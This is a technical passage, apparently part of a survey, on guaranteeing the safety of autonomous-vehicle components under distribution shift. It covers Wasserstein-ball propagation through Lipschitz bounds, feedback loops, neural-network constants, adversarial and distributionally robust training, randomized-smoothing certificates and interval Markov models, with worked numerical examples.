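The same factor L holds for Wasserstein distances of higher order. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distance between the pushforwards equals the smallest value of the second expression over all plans. The first inequality is therefore exact for the plan that attains this minimum. The slack comes mostly from the second inequality, which assumes the module stretches every move by the maximum factor.

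A module can also change between testing and deployment, for example when brakes wear. Let f be the module as tested, g the module as it behaves in use, and δ the Wasserstein distance between their outputs on the deployment inputs. The triangle inequality gives

$$W_1(g\#Q, f\#P) \;\le\; W_1(g\#Q, f\#Q) + W_1(f\#Q, f\#P) \;\le\; \delta + L\varepsilon,$$

so along a chain of modules the radius follows

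$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = L_k\,\varepsilon_k + \delta_k .$$

If perception, planning and control have constants 3, 2 and 1.5, the initial radius is 0.05, and the planner itself has a shift of 0.02, then the radius becomes 0.15 after perception, 2 × 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.32 after planning, and 0.48 after control. The initial radius accounts for 0.45 of the final 0.48 because all three modules amplify it. The planner's shift, which only control amplifies, accounts for the other 0.03.

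If the final radius is in metres, it is too large to be of much use. The simple bound on collision probability given earlier was P(gap ≤ t) + ε/t. With ε = 0.48 m, the second term falls to 5% at t = 9.6 m, so the car would need to stay almost ten metres from nearly everyone to keep the bound small.

The recursion also requires δ to hold on deployment inputs, which engineers may not have. If they measured δ on the old inputs, they can apply the triangle inequality in the other order, but then L must be the constant of the changed module g.

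Many planners have no finite Lipschitz constant. A planner may pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right, and at the point where the decision flips, a millimetre of movement changes the path by metres. A detector that reports an obstacle only above a confidence threshold has the same problem.

### Growth in a feedback loop

In a control loop, the vehicle's state after one step is the input to the next, so the radius passes through the same map again and again. If every step has constant L and adds a shift δ, then for L ≠ 1

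$$\varepsilon_t = L^t\,\varepsilon_0 + \delta\,\frac{1-L^t}{1-L}.$$

When L is below 1, the loop is contracting and the radius settles at δ/(1 − L), which is 0.2 for δ = 0.02 and L = 0.9, however long the vehicle drives. With the same δ and L = 1, fifty steps add 1.0 to the initial radius. With L = 1.1, the radius reaches about 23 after fifty steps, even if it starts at zero.

Figueiredo and colleagues prove a similar limit for a method that replaces the state distribution with a finite set of weighted points at every step. If each replacement changes the distribution by at most η in Wasserstein distance, the total error in a contracting loop tends to at most Lη/(1 − L). The extra factor of L appears because each replacement comes before the step, which then multiplies the replacement error by up to L.

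A constant below 1 is sufficient for the radius to stay bounded but isn't necessary. Consider the linear loop

$$x_{t+1} = M x_t, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every initial error eventually dies out in this loop, but an error in the second coordinate feeds into the first before it does, so M can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1.53 in a single step. Applying the Lipschitz rule at each of fifty steps gives a bound of 1.53⁵⁰, about 1.7 billion. The norm of M⁵⁰, which is the largest factor by which the fifty steps can actually stretch a vector, is 0.29. Treating the whole run as one map avoids the blow-up, but doing so is easy for a linear system and hard for most others.

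### Lipschitz constants of neural networks

A typical network alternates between multiplying by a matrix and applying a simple function to each unit. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative values by zero, so its slope is always between 0 and 1 and it never stretches a distance. This gives an easy upper bound,

$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_n\|,$$

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. The bound assumes that each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous layers stretched most, and that every unit lets its signal through.

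The product bound can be much larger than the Lipschitz constant, even for a simple function. The absolute value, for example, is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two hidden units. Its true constant is 1, but both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Ten stacked copies still compute |x|, with constant 1, but the bound grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, uses a semidefinite program to find a smaller constant. The program accounts for how the layers fit together and assumes only that each unit's slope lies between 0 and 1. In the absolute-value network, the overall slope is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two units, so it can't exceed 1 in size, and LipSDP returns exactly 1. If the network instead computes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the overall slope is s₁ + s₂, and LipSDP returns 2 instead of the true value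 of 1 because its constraints don't include the fact that the two units are never active at the same time.

An exact calculation has to determine which combinations of units can be active together. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. LipSDP is less limited, but its matrices have a row for every unit, so it suits a small model of vehicle dynamics better than an image detector with millions of units.

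*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) plans manoeuvres for a tractor with a trailer, using a motion model that includes a neural network. LipSDP certified a Lipschitz constant of 1.21 per time step. The manoeuvres take about 90 steps, and 1.21⁹⁰ is about 28 million, so an initial radius of one micrometre would grow to 28 metres. Even a constant of 1.05, which Lipschitz regularisation in training might achieve, would multiply the radius by 81 over the same 90 steps.

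### Exact propagation

The Lipschitz constant records only the largest stretch and ignores its direction. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and Dörfler (2023), in *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty*, keep the direction by changing the way of measuring distance instead of the radius. Let c be the cost of a move and let A be a matrix that can produce every output. They prove, for costs that grow with ordinary Euclidean distance, that

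$$A\#\,\mathcal{B}^{c}_{\varepsilon}(P) = \mathcal{B}^{\,c\circ A^{\dagger}}_{\varepsilon}(A\#P).$$

Here 𝓑 is the ball with the given transport cost and radius, and the pseudoinverse A† maps each output to the smallest input that produces it. The transport cost of moving an output equals the cost of the input move that causes it.

For example, suppose a control step multiplies sideways errors by 3 and forward errors by 0.1, and the radius is 0.05 m. In the exact set, the distribution can move by up to 0.15 m sideways but only 0.005 m forward. The Lipschitz rule allows 0.15 m in both directions, which is 30 times too much in the forward direction. Aolaritei and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a matrix sets every coordinate but the last to zero and multiplies the last by n. This removes all uncertainty from the other coordinates, yet the Lipschitz ball still contains distributions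 spread out by up to nε along them.

The Lipschitz rule can also give too small a radius when authors define the ball by the average squared distance without taking a final square root, as some do. Doubling every input then multiplies the cost by four, so the correct radius is 4ε, but the rule gives 2ε. Aolaritei and colleagues warn of this, although their example uses plain distance, for which a factor of two is enough.

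*Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* (Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2022) extends exact propagation to nonlinear maps that are bijective, so each output comes from exactly one input. Such a map only relabels the points, so no information about distances is lost. For other maps, the paper gives an upper bound. The equations of a vehicle's motion are often invertible over one time step. A perception module almost never is, because countless images show a pedestrian in the same place, so the exact result helps with control but not with perception.

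### Bounds for each region

The steepest part of a function sets its Lipschitz constant, even if the system hardly ever operates there. Figueiredo and colleagues reduce the influence of rare steep regions. They approximate the nominal distribution by points cᵢ with probabilities πᵢ, and for each point they look for a slope αᵢ and an allowance βᵢ such that every input x satisfies

$$d(f(x), f(c_i)) \le \alpha_i\, d(x, c_i) + \beta_i .$$

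For distances of order 1, the radius after the module is then at most

$$\alpha_{\max}\,(\varepsilon + \varepsilon_d) + \sum_i \pi_i\,\beta_i ,$$

where ε_d is the distance between the nominal distribution and its approximation. A region with a small πᵢ can have a large βᵢ at little cost, which leaves a smaller slope for everything else.

This works even for a function that jumps. Suppose a braking rule turns the distance to an obstacle into a speed. The speed changes by 0.5 m/s per metre and also jumps by 1 m/s at the distance that triggers a stop, so the Lipschitz constant is infinite. Suppose also that the nominal distribution consists of points, so ε_d = 0, and that 99% of encounters are at least 10 m from the jump. Any of these that crosses the jump must move by some d ≥ 10 m, which changes the speed by at most 0.5d + 1 ≤ 0.6d, so a slope of 0.6 covers them with no allowance. The remaining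 1% need the same slope and an allowance of 1 m/s. An input radius of 0.05 m therefore gives an output radius of at most 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.04 m/s.

Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added random noise and bounded the order-2 distance between the true state distribution and their point-based approximation of it. The last column shows that distance as estimated from 500,000 simulated samples.

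| Step | Global Lipschitz constant | Regional bounds | Simulation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 1.44 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 98.97 | 3.00 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 | 0.068 |

The global bound roughly doubles at each later step, which implies a constant of about 2. The regional bound levels off because the car's position and speed have limits. For large radii, the method sets most of the slopes to zero and uses only the allowances, which are the greatest possible distances between outputs. The bound then no longer depends on the incoming radius, so it guarantees little more than that the car is somewhere in its valley. The regional bound is far smaller than 10¹⁴, but at step 10 it is still about 40 times the simulated distance.

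The gap was smaller for a three-dimensional neural network layer that contracts. After 50 steps, the global bound was 0.36, the regional bound 0.16 and the simulated distance 0.01. For a linear system of four connected water tanks, the global and regional bounds were equal, because a linear map is equally steep everywhere.

### Learning a new ball along the way

Figueiredo and colleagues' 2026 planner uses the crude Lipschitz rule because it is fast. It grows a tree of possible motions and multiplies the radius by the Lipschitz constant at each step. To keep the radius from growing too far, it then picks a promising node and simulates many runs up to that node with unused noise samples. It learns a new, smaller ball from the states those runs reach and starts a new tree there.

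The learning step divides the space into a few cells, typically four, and counts how many samples fall into each. Exact binomial confidence intervals then limit each cell's true probability, and an optimisation finds the largest Wasserstein distance that these limits allow. A separate bound limits the probability that a sample falls outside all the cells.

The planner found a safe plan in all 20 trials on each of five benchmarks, including the tractor with its trailer. Without re-learning, it found no safe plans in the same total number of search iterations. The trailer plans had about 92 steps and used about ten re-learnings. If these were evenly spaced, the constant of 1.21 compounded over only about nine steps at a time, giving a factor of 5.6 instead of 28 million.

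Re-learning doesn't succeed under distribution shift because it uses only samples of the recorded noise. If the noise in deployment differs, the planner would have to propagate a radius for that difference through every step, and the Lipschitz rule would again make the radius enormous.

### Controllers that keep the radius small

So far the controller has been fixed, but engineers can choose one that amplifies shifts less. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, include this aim in a guarantee for learned controllers. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average loss of a controller drawn at random from a distribution that engineers may choose after seeing the data. Let R̂(K) be the average loss of controller K on n recorded disturbances, and L(K) the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the disturbance. They prove that, with high probability over the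 data,

$$\mathbb{E}_K\Big[\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\text{loss of } K]\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_K\big[\hat R(K) + L(K)\,\varepsilon\big] + C_n .$$

The term C_n covers sampling error. It grows when the chosen distribution of controllers is far from one fixed in advance, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The penalty L(K)ε, which Herceg and Antunes write as L(K)ρ, covers the distribution shift and doesn't shrink with more data. By the same transport argument as before, moving the disturbances by ε on average can change the average loss by at most L(K)ε.

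For a linear system, one matrix maps the disturbances of a whole run to all of its states and control inputs. If the loss is the length of the vector of these states and inputs, suitably weighted, then L(K) is at most the norm of the weighted matrix. Because this bound uses the matrix for the whole run, it avoids the step-by-step product that went wrong for M⁵⁰.

Herceg and Antunes tested the bound over ten steps on a double integrator, a simple model of an object's position and speed. The disturbance vector for a run had 22 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its typical length was about 0.09. The radius was 0.08, so the shift was nearly as large as the disturbances. The bound without the penalty fell below the actual cost at every sample size, while the bound with the penalty held.

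The second bound held, as expected, because the chosen shift was inside the ball. A more informative result is that the controller trained with the penalty also had a lower cost under the shift. However, the guarantee concerns an average control cost, so to limit collisions, one would still have to convert a radius into a collision probability, as in the earlier bounds.

In Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis*, the size of the ambiguity set itself depends on the controller. System level synthesis is a technique that optimises the closed-loop map from disturbances to states and inputs directly and then derives the controller from it. The engineers here know the linear dynamics only approximately, with an error of at most e in each system matrix. Let G be the largest factor by which the planned loop amplifies disturbances after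 a one-step delay, D the average distance between the trajectories predicted for the new controller and the recorded ones, and κ a bound on the Wasserstein distance between recorded and true disturbances. For any γ below 1 with eG < γ, the true closed-loop distribution lies within

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D + \frac{\kappa\, G}{1-\gamma}$$

of the predicted one.

With a model error of e = 0.02 and G = 10, γ can be just above 0.2, and the radius is about 0.25D + 12.5κ. A more aggressive controller with G = 25 needs γ above 0.5, which gives a radius of about D + 50κ. At G = 50 no valid γ exists, so there is no guarantee. Changing a controller gradually helps reduce the first term, because D is small when the new controller behaves much like the one that collected the data.

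Micheli and colleagues use κ for sampling error only. If the disturbance distribution also shifts by a Wasserstein distance r in deployment, replacing κ with κ + r accounts for the shift, by the triangle inequality. The loop then amplifies r by the same factor of 12.5 or 50.

The certified value of κ is a problem even without a shift, because it shrinks only like N^(−1/(nT)) for N recorded runs, n state variables and T steps. With two variables and ten steps, halving κ takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many runs. Micheli and colleagues suggest tuning κ by cross-validation in practice, which gives up the finite-sample guarantee.

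Aolaritei and colleagues offer a much better rate for disturbances that are independent across steps and follow the same distribution. One can learn a ball for the noise at a single step and multiply its radius, measured in squared distance, by the number of steps. For two-dimensional noise, that radius shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is now the number of noise samples. But a crosswind that lasts for the whole run violates the independence assumption.

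### Intervals on transition probabilities

None of these methods is practical for a large perception network, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to bound and its inputs lack a good measure of distance. An alternative is to leave images out of the model and describe only how often perception makes each kind of error. A Markov chain divides the system's behaviour into states and gives the probability of each transition between them. An interval Markov model gives a range for each probability instead of a single value. Working backwards from the end of the run gives the worst case. In each state, the adversary assigns as much probability as the intervals allow to the most dangerous successor, then to the next most dangerous, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

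Suppose a car has three chances to detect an obstacle as it approaches. The probability of a miss, estimated from tests, is 20–30% from far away, 5–10% at middle distance and 1–2% close up. The worst-case probability of missing all three times is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.06%.

Errors in such a model add up over time instead of multiplying. If the probabilities at each step are off by at most 0.001 in total variation, then the failure probability changes by at most 0.09 over 90 steps. A change of 0.09 is still large for a safety claim, but it is much less severe than a factor of 28 million.

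The method relies on the Markov assumption that the next step depends only on the current state. If low sun causes all three misses, they occur together, and the probability that the car misses the obstacle every time can be as high as 2%, more than thirty times the calculated worst case. Adding the lighting to the state would fix this, but each added variable multiplies the number of states, and every state needs enough test data to keep its intervals narrow.

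Peper, Miao and colleagues verify a set of models in the form of an interval model of this kind. For each new environment, they only have to compute the posterior probability that the system there lies inside the set, without repeating the computationally intensive verification.

An example with a single interval shows how much data this can take. Suppose the verified range for the miss rate is 5–10% and the new environment yields 7 misses in 100 trials. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the true rate lies in the range is only 67%, even though the observed rate of 7% is well inside it. With 70 misses in 1,000 trials, the posterior probability is over 99%.

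In the smaller sample, 33% of the posterior probability lies outside the interval, and 13 points of that are for miss rates below 5%, which would make the car safer. Setting the lower end of the interval to zero would raise the posterior probability inside it to 80% without changing the worst case. A full model has many intervals, and the new environment lies inside the model only if all of them hold. With fifty independent intervals at 99% each, the probability of this is about 61%.

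## How is distributional robustness related to adversarial training?

The methods described so far start with a trained component and compensate for its weaknesses with larger prediction sets, stricter risk limits or gentler controllers. Engineers can also train the component itself to perform well over an ambiguity set. Adversarial training, a well-known technique in image classification, comes close to this. Researchers developed it because a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. During training, an algorithm searches around each example for the change of size at most ε that raises the network's loss the most, and the network then learns from the altered example.

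### Three losses on one scale

Let ℓ(z) be the loss on an example z, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Ordinary training minimises the average loss under the nominal distribution P, which corresponds to a radius of zero. Adversarial training and distributionally robust training minimise, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{d(z',Z)\le\varepsilon}\ell(z')\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{W_k(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)].$$

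The adversarial loss equals the distributionally robust loss over a Wasserstein ball of order infinity and radius ε. For any distribution Q in that ball, some transport plan moves no example farther than ε. The loss where an example ends up is therefore at most the worst loss within ε of where it started. Averaging over examples shows that the expected loss under Q is at most the adversarial loss. Moving every example to its worst point within ε produces a distribution in the ball that reaches this bound.

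In a ball of finite order, ε limits an average, so the adversary can leave some examples alone and move others farther. Take two equally likely images, each with a loss of 0.2. Darkening the first by an amount m raises its loss by m, and darkening the second by m raises its loss by 3m. With ε = 0.1, the worst cases are:

| Objective | Darkening of the two images | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 and 0 | 0.20 |
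| Adversarial (order infinity) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.045 and 0.134 | 0.42 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.50 |

At equal radius, the order-infinity Wasserstein ball lies inside the order-2 ball, which lies inside the order-1 ball, so the worst-case loss can only stay the same or rise from one to the next. In the example, the added loss is ε times the mean slope (2) for order infinity, the root-mean-square slope (2.24) for order 2, and the largest slope (3) for order 1. Adversarial training at a given ε protects against fewer distributions than training against an order-1 ball of the same radius, and the difference in loss is largest when a few examples are much more sensitive than the rest.

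### A dual for any loss

The earlier dual for failure probabilities is a special case of a formula for any continuous loss, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success as its limit. Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving z to z′ and b the budget for the average cost. For order 1, c is the distance and b = ε. For order 2, c is the squared distance and b = ε². Then

$$\sup_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\big\{\lambda b+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\lambda(Z)]\big\}, \qquad \varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')\},$$

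where Q ranges over the ball. The function φ_λ is the worst penalised loss, the highest loss an adversary can reach from z after paying a price λ per unit of cost.

By definition, ℓ(z′) is at most φ_λ(z) + λc(z, z′) for every move from z to z′, so the same averaging as for failure probabilities shows that the right-hand side is never smaller than the left. For a fixed λ, let every example move to the point that maximises its penalised loss, and let b_λ be the average of c over these moves. The resulting average loss is E[φ_λ] + λb_λ, so the formula is exact for the budget b_λ. The dual thus replaces a search over distributions with a separate search for each example, all using the same λ.

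### Inner ascent with a penalty

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turn the dual into a training method. They fix the price λ instead of the radius and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a training example z.
2. Starting from z, climb the penalised loss ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖² by gradient ascent (15 steps in their experiments). The label stays fixed.
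3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss at the point reached.

Standard adversarial training follows the same steps with a hard limit on ‖z′ − z‖ in place of the penalty. Both versions can underestimate the worst case, because the loss may have many peaks around an example and the ascent may stop at a low one. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units.

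The penalty removes this difficulty when the loss is smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most M per unit of distance. The upward curvature of the loss is then at most M, and the penalty subtracts 2λ from this curvature. If 2λ is larger than M, the penalised loss has a single peak and the ascent converges to it quickly. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as λ ≥ M because they assume only that the cost has a curvature of at least 1. ReLU has a kink at zero, so no finite M exists for ReLU networks. Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units, which have no kink. Training this way takes five to ten times as long as usual.

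Smoothness also limits how much robustness the method can prove. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so the example has moved a distance of

$$\|z'-z\| = \frac{\|\nabla\ell(z')\|}{2\lambda} < \frac{\|\nabla\ell(z')\|}{M}.$$

With a slope of 1 and M = 10, no example moves farther than 0.1. If a network's loss surface is very uneven, M is large and the proof covers only a small neighbourhood of the data.

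### What the certificate covers

After training, the dual gives a bound on the worst-case loss. With n training examples and probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the data,

$$\sup_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \;\le\; \lambda b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(z_i)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

for every budget b and every λ at once. Apart from the error term, the bound is tightest at the budget that the ascent itself used, which is the average squared distance the training examples moved.

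The certificate bounds the average loss, but a contract has to bound the probability of failure. For a classifier, the first bound implies the second. When a classifier mislabels an example, it gives the true class a probability of at most ½, so the logarithmic loss on that example is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the certified bound on the average loss is 0.1, the error rate is at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, for every distribution in the ball.

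The error term ε_n(t) is a serious weakness. It grows roughly like √(d/n) for a network with d weights trained on n images, and for a million weights and 60,000 images that factor alone is about 4. Sinha and colleagues concede that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the term out when they plot the certificate. Applying the dual to a test set avoids the term, but the result then covers only distributions near those test images.

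They tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The penalised loss had a single peak for 98% of the training images, so the theory didn't apply to all of them. Every trained network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under small attacks, the new method made fewer errors than ordinary training and three standard forms of adversarial training. Larger attacks require a smaller λ, which breaks the smoothness condition. Under those attacks, the new method did worse than the standard forms.

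### Order-1 balls and Lipschitz penalties

For a ball of order 1, the dual leads to the same Lipschitz penalty as in the bound for learned controllers, and it also shows when that penalty is exact. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss. At a price λ = L, moving an example by a distance d raises its loss by at most Ld and costs Ld, so the adversary gains nothing by moving it. Then φ_λ = ℓ, and the dual gives

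$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]+L\varepsilon.$$

In the example with two images, L = 3 and the bound is 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is exact. Suppose instead that the second image's loss stops rising after a darkening of 0.1. The adversary's best option is then to darken both images by 0.1, which gives an average loss of 0.4, but the bound is still 0.5. The bound is exact only if the adversary can use the whole budget on moves along which the loss rises at its maximum rate, or arbitrarily close to it.

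Linear regression meets this condition. If only the inputs x can move, the absolute error |y − w·x| can keep growing at the rate ‖w‖, so the worst-case average error is the original average plus ε‖w‖. Robust training is then ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, which statisticians have long used against overfitting. Adversarial training gives the same result because every example has the same maximum slope. Sinha and colleagues note that such exact equivalences exist only for a limited class of convex losses. For a neural network, the penalty is still an upper bound on the increase in loss, but the constant L is hard to compute and usually far too large.

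### Noise in place of a Lipschitz bound

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the network's Lipschitz constant by adding random noise to each input before the network classifies it. Two similar inputs then produce overlapping distributions of noisy inputs. Whatever the network does with them, its chance of being correct can differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this distance is

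$$\psi(d)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where d is the distance between the inputs. Averaging over a transport plan and applying Jensen's inequality, which works because ψ is concave, shows that accuracy falls by at most ψ(ε) for any shift in the order-1 ball of radius ε. For small shifts this is about 0.4ε/σ, so the noise gives any network a known Lipschitz constant. A radius of σ/4 costs at most 10 percentage points, and a radius of σ costs at most 38.

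The method needs one noisy copy per input, and computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. The guarantee covers accuracy over the whole distribution, not any single prediction. It also holds against an attacker who uses the perturbation budget only on selected inputs. Kumar and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered only images whose predictions a small change could flip, and the certified accuracy was well above an undefended network's accuracy under this attack.

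They also certify robustness to colour changes. The noise scales the red, green and blue channels by random factors, and the distance between two images is the size of the colour change that turns one into the other. With this distance, a faint brightening doesn't count as a huge change, as it does when pixel differences are summed.

For some changes, the guarantee does not depend on the radius. Rotating an image's hues by a uniformly random angle before passing it to the network gives the image and any hue-shifted copy the same distribution of inputs, so ψ = 0. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues used this method to certify 87.9% accuracy under hue shifts of any size. By passing the network one randomly chosen colour channel instead, they certified 87.1% accuracy under any colour shift of the kind they define.

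These figures hold for a narrow kind of shift. The distance between two images is infinite unless the chosen transformation turns one into the other, and no hue rotation turns a picture of one street into a picture of another. Even a small change in the mix of scenes, such as more night driving, therefore lies outside every ball of finite radius. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

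### From an adversarial radius to a Wasserstein radius

A component that withstands every perturbation up to a distance R also has some protection against shifts in an order-1 ball. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove this for a broad class of models fitted by convex optimisation. They start from the earlier bound for near misses, with R as the chosen distance. For a Wasserstein radius μ, Markov's inequality limits the share of examples that move farther than R to μ/R, so

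$$\text{failure probability after the shift}\;\le\;\text{adversarial failure probability}+\frac{\mu}{R}.$$

Campi and colleagues add a way to estimate the first term without test data. They count the training examples that some perturbation of size up to R would turn into failures, and those on the edge of failure, then convert this count into a confidence bound. They can repeat the calculation for several values of R and keep the best result, though this slightly lowers the confidence.

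In one example, Campi and colleagues drew 500 points uniformly from a disc of radius 1 and took their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. On average, about 5% of the disc lies outside such a hull. For a Wasserstein radius of μ = 0.001, the best choice of R was 0.023. The total bound on the chance that a new point falls outside the hull was then 20.9%, of which the ratio μ/R contributes 4.3 percentage points. They also constructed a harmful shift that moves points from just inside the edge of the hull to just outside it. Under this shift, the probability was 11.8%, which is more than half the bound and more than twice the 5% average without a shift.

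Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the theorem to control. They use recorded trajectories to estimate a reachable set for each time step, a region that should contain the system's state at that step. They perturb the trajectories during fitting, and the bound on the chance that a new trajectory ever leaves its sets gets the same extra term μ/R. In simulations of a system with two state variables, they fitted balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (polytopes with a centre of symmetry) to 1,000 trajectories of 25 steps. They then shifted the means of the starting state and the noise slightly and increased their spread by at most 5%. For all three shapes, trajectories left the sets less often than the bound allowed. They warn that the extra term can grow a lot under larger shifts unless one chooses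 a different R.

Because of this ratio, a strict guarantee requires a large R, just as a planner needs large clearances under an order-1 ball. A contract with a failure probability of 0.1% requires an R more than 1,000 times the Wasserstein radius. Adversarial training at a distance R therefore gives a useful guarantee of this kind only for shifts that are much smaller than R on average.

### Small radii and lost accuracy

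Natural shifts are often far larger than the radii that these methods can certify in pixel space. Kumar and colleagues used pixel noise with σ = 0.4 in one experiment, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that noise level, the guarantee limits the loss of accuracy to 10 percentage points only for radii up to about 0.1. Brightening all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by half of one grey level out of 255 already exceeds this radius, and nightfall changes an image by far more.

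The guarantee is much stronger when the distance suits the shift. For colour changes, Kumar and colleagues used noise with σ = 10, and halving the red channel in every image is a shift of at most 1. Accuracy is then guaranteed to fall by no more than 4 percentage points. But noise that strong usually makes one channel so much brighter than the other two that the images are almost a single colour, and the network has to classify them without the information in the other channels.

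This loss of information lowers accuracy even when no shift occurs. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced ResNet-110 in 2015, reported about 93% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while Kumar and colleagues certify 87.9% for the same architecture under hue shifts. This suggests a loss of around five percentage points, though the comparison is rough because the training differed and the 87.9% is a lower bound. Campi and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered data or widened the gap between training and test accuracy.

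Adversarial robustness can make a predicted range wider instead of causing more errors. On flight data, Campi and colleagues fitted a band meant to contain an uncertain output, once in the ordinary way and once with 15 perturbed copies of each data point. The robust band was 18% wider, and its upper bound on adversarial failures was 2.9%, compared with 12.0% for the ordinary band. Because it was wider, it also missed fewer unperturbed test points, 0.2% instead of 1.4%. A planner that has to avoid such a band would have less space available.

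Robust training can unavoidably reduce a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a detector can recognise pedestrians by fine texture or by outline. Texture works 99% of the time in clear images but only 50% in blurred ones, while outline works 95% of the time in both. Robust training against blur favours outline. A detector that uses outline makes five times as many errors in clear images as one that uses texture, and its overall accuracy is higher only if more than about 8% of deployment images are blurred.

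## Why are these guarantees conservative, and do structured models of shift make them tighter?

Larger prediction sets, wider clearances and robust training all give up some performance to protect against shifts, including some that could never happen. In the earlier night-driving example, the detector's failure rate after the shift is 0.83%, but balls just large enough to contain that shift give worst-case failure rates between 10% and 39%.

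### Where the slack comes from

Most of this gap arises because the balls allow shifts that turn successes into failures, whereas the real shift only made night encounters more common. The gap also comes from using one radius for every direction of change. The worst case then puts the entire shift into whichever feature does the most damage, even if that feature hardly varies in practice.

Guarantees also become looser when engineers bound components separately and add the results. Suppose the detector fails in 4% of encounters in low sun and never at night, while the trajectory predictor fails in 4% of encounters at night and never in low sun. If the mix of the two conditions is unknown, each component has a worst case of 4%, and the sum is 8%. But the total is 4% for every possible mix, because the encounters can't all be in low sun and all at night. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants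 of successive modules similarly combines worst cases that may not occur together.

### Charging more for unlikely changes

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian when the darkness of the scene plus five times the camera's tilt exceeds a threshold. It misses nobody in 100 recorded encounters, but in ten of them it would miss if darkness increased by 0.5 or tilt by 0.1. The other 90 are far from the threshold. Suppose also that the shift is bounded by a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.01, in which a unit of darkness counts the same as a unit of tilt. The worst-case shift then tilts the camera. Each encounter has weight 0.01, so each miss uses 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the radius, all ten encounters fail, and the worst-case miss rate is 10%. If the camera is fixed and only the darkness can change, each miss uses 0.005 and the worst-case rate is 2%.

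The worst case is still 2% even if tilt is allowed, provided that a unit of tilt uses at least five times as much of the shift budget as a unit of darkness. The adversary then gains nothing by tilting the camera.

Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, set such costs from rough expert knowledge. For each numerical feature, the engineer states a range ±u and the probability ρ that the feature's change stays within it. If the changes follow a Laplace distribution, the cost per unit is

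$$\gamma = \frac{-\ln(1-\rho)}{u}.$$

The method assigns a cost of 1.6 per unit to darkness that stays within ±1 with probability 80%, and 30 per unit to tilt that stays within ±0.1 with probability 95%. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the method assumes that label proportions stay the same.

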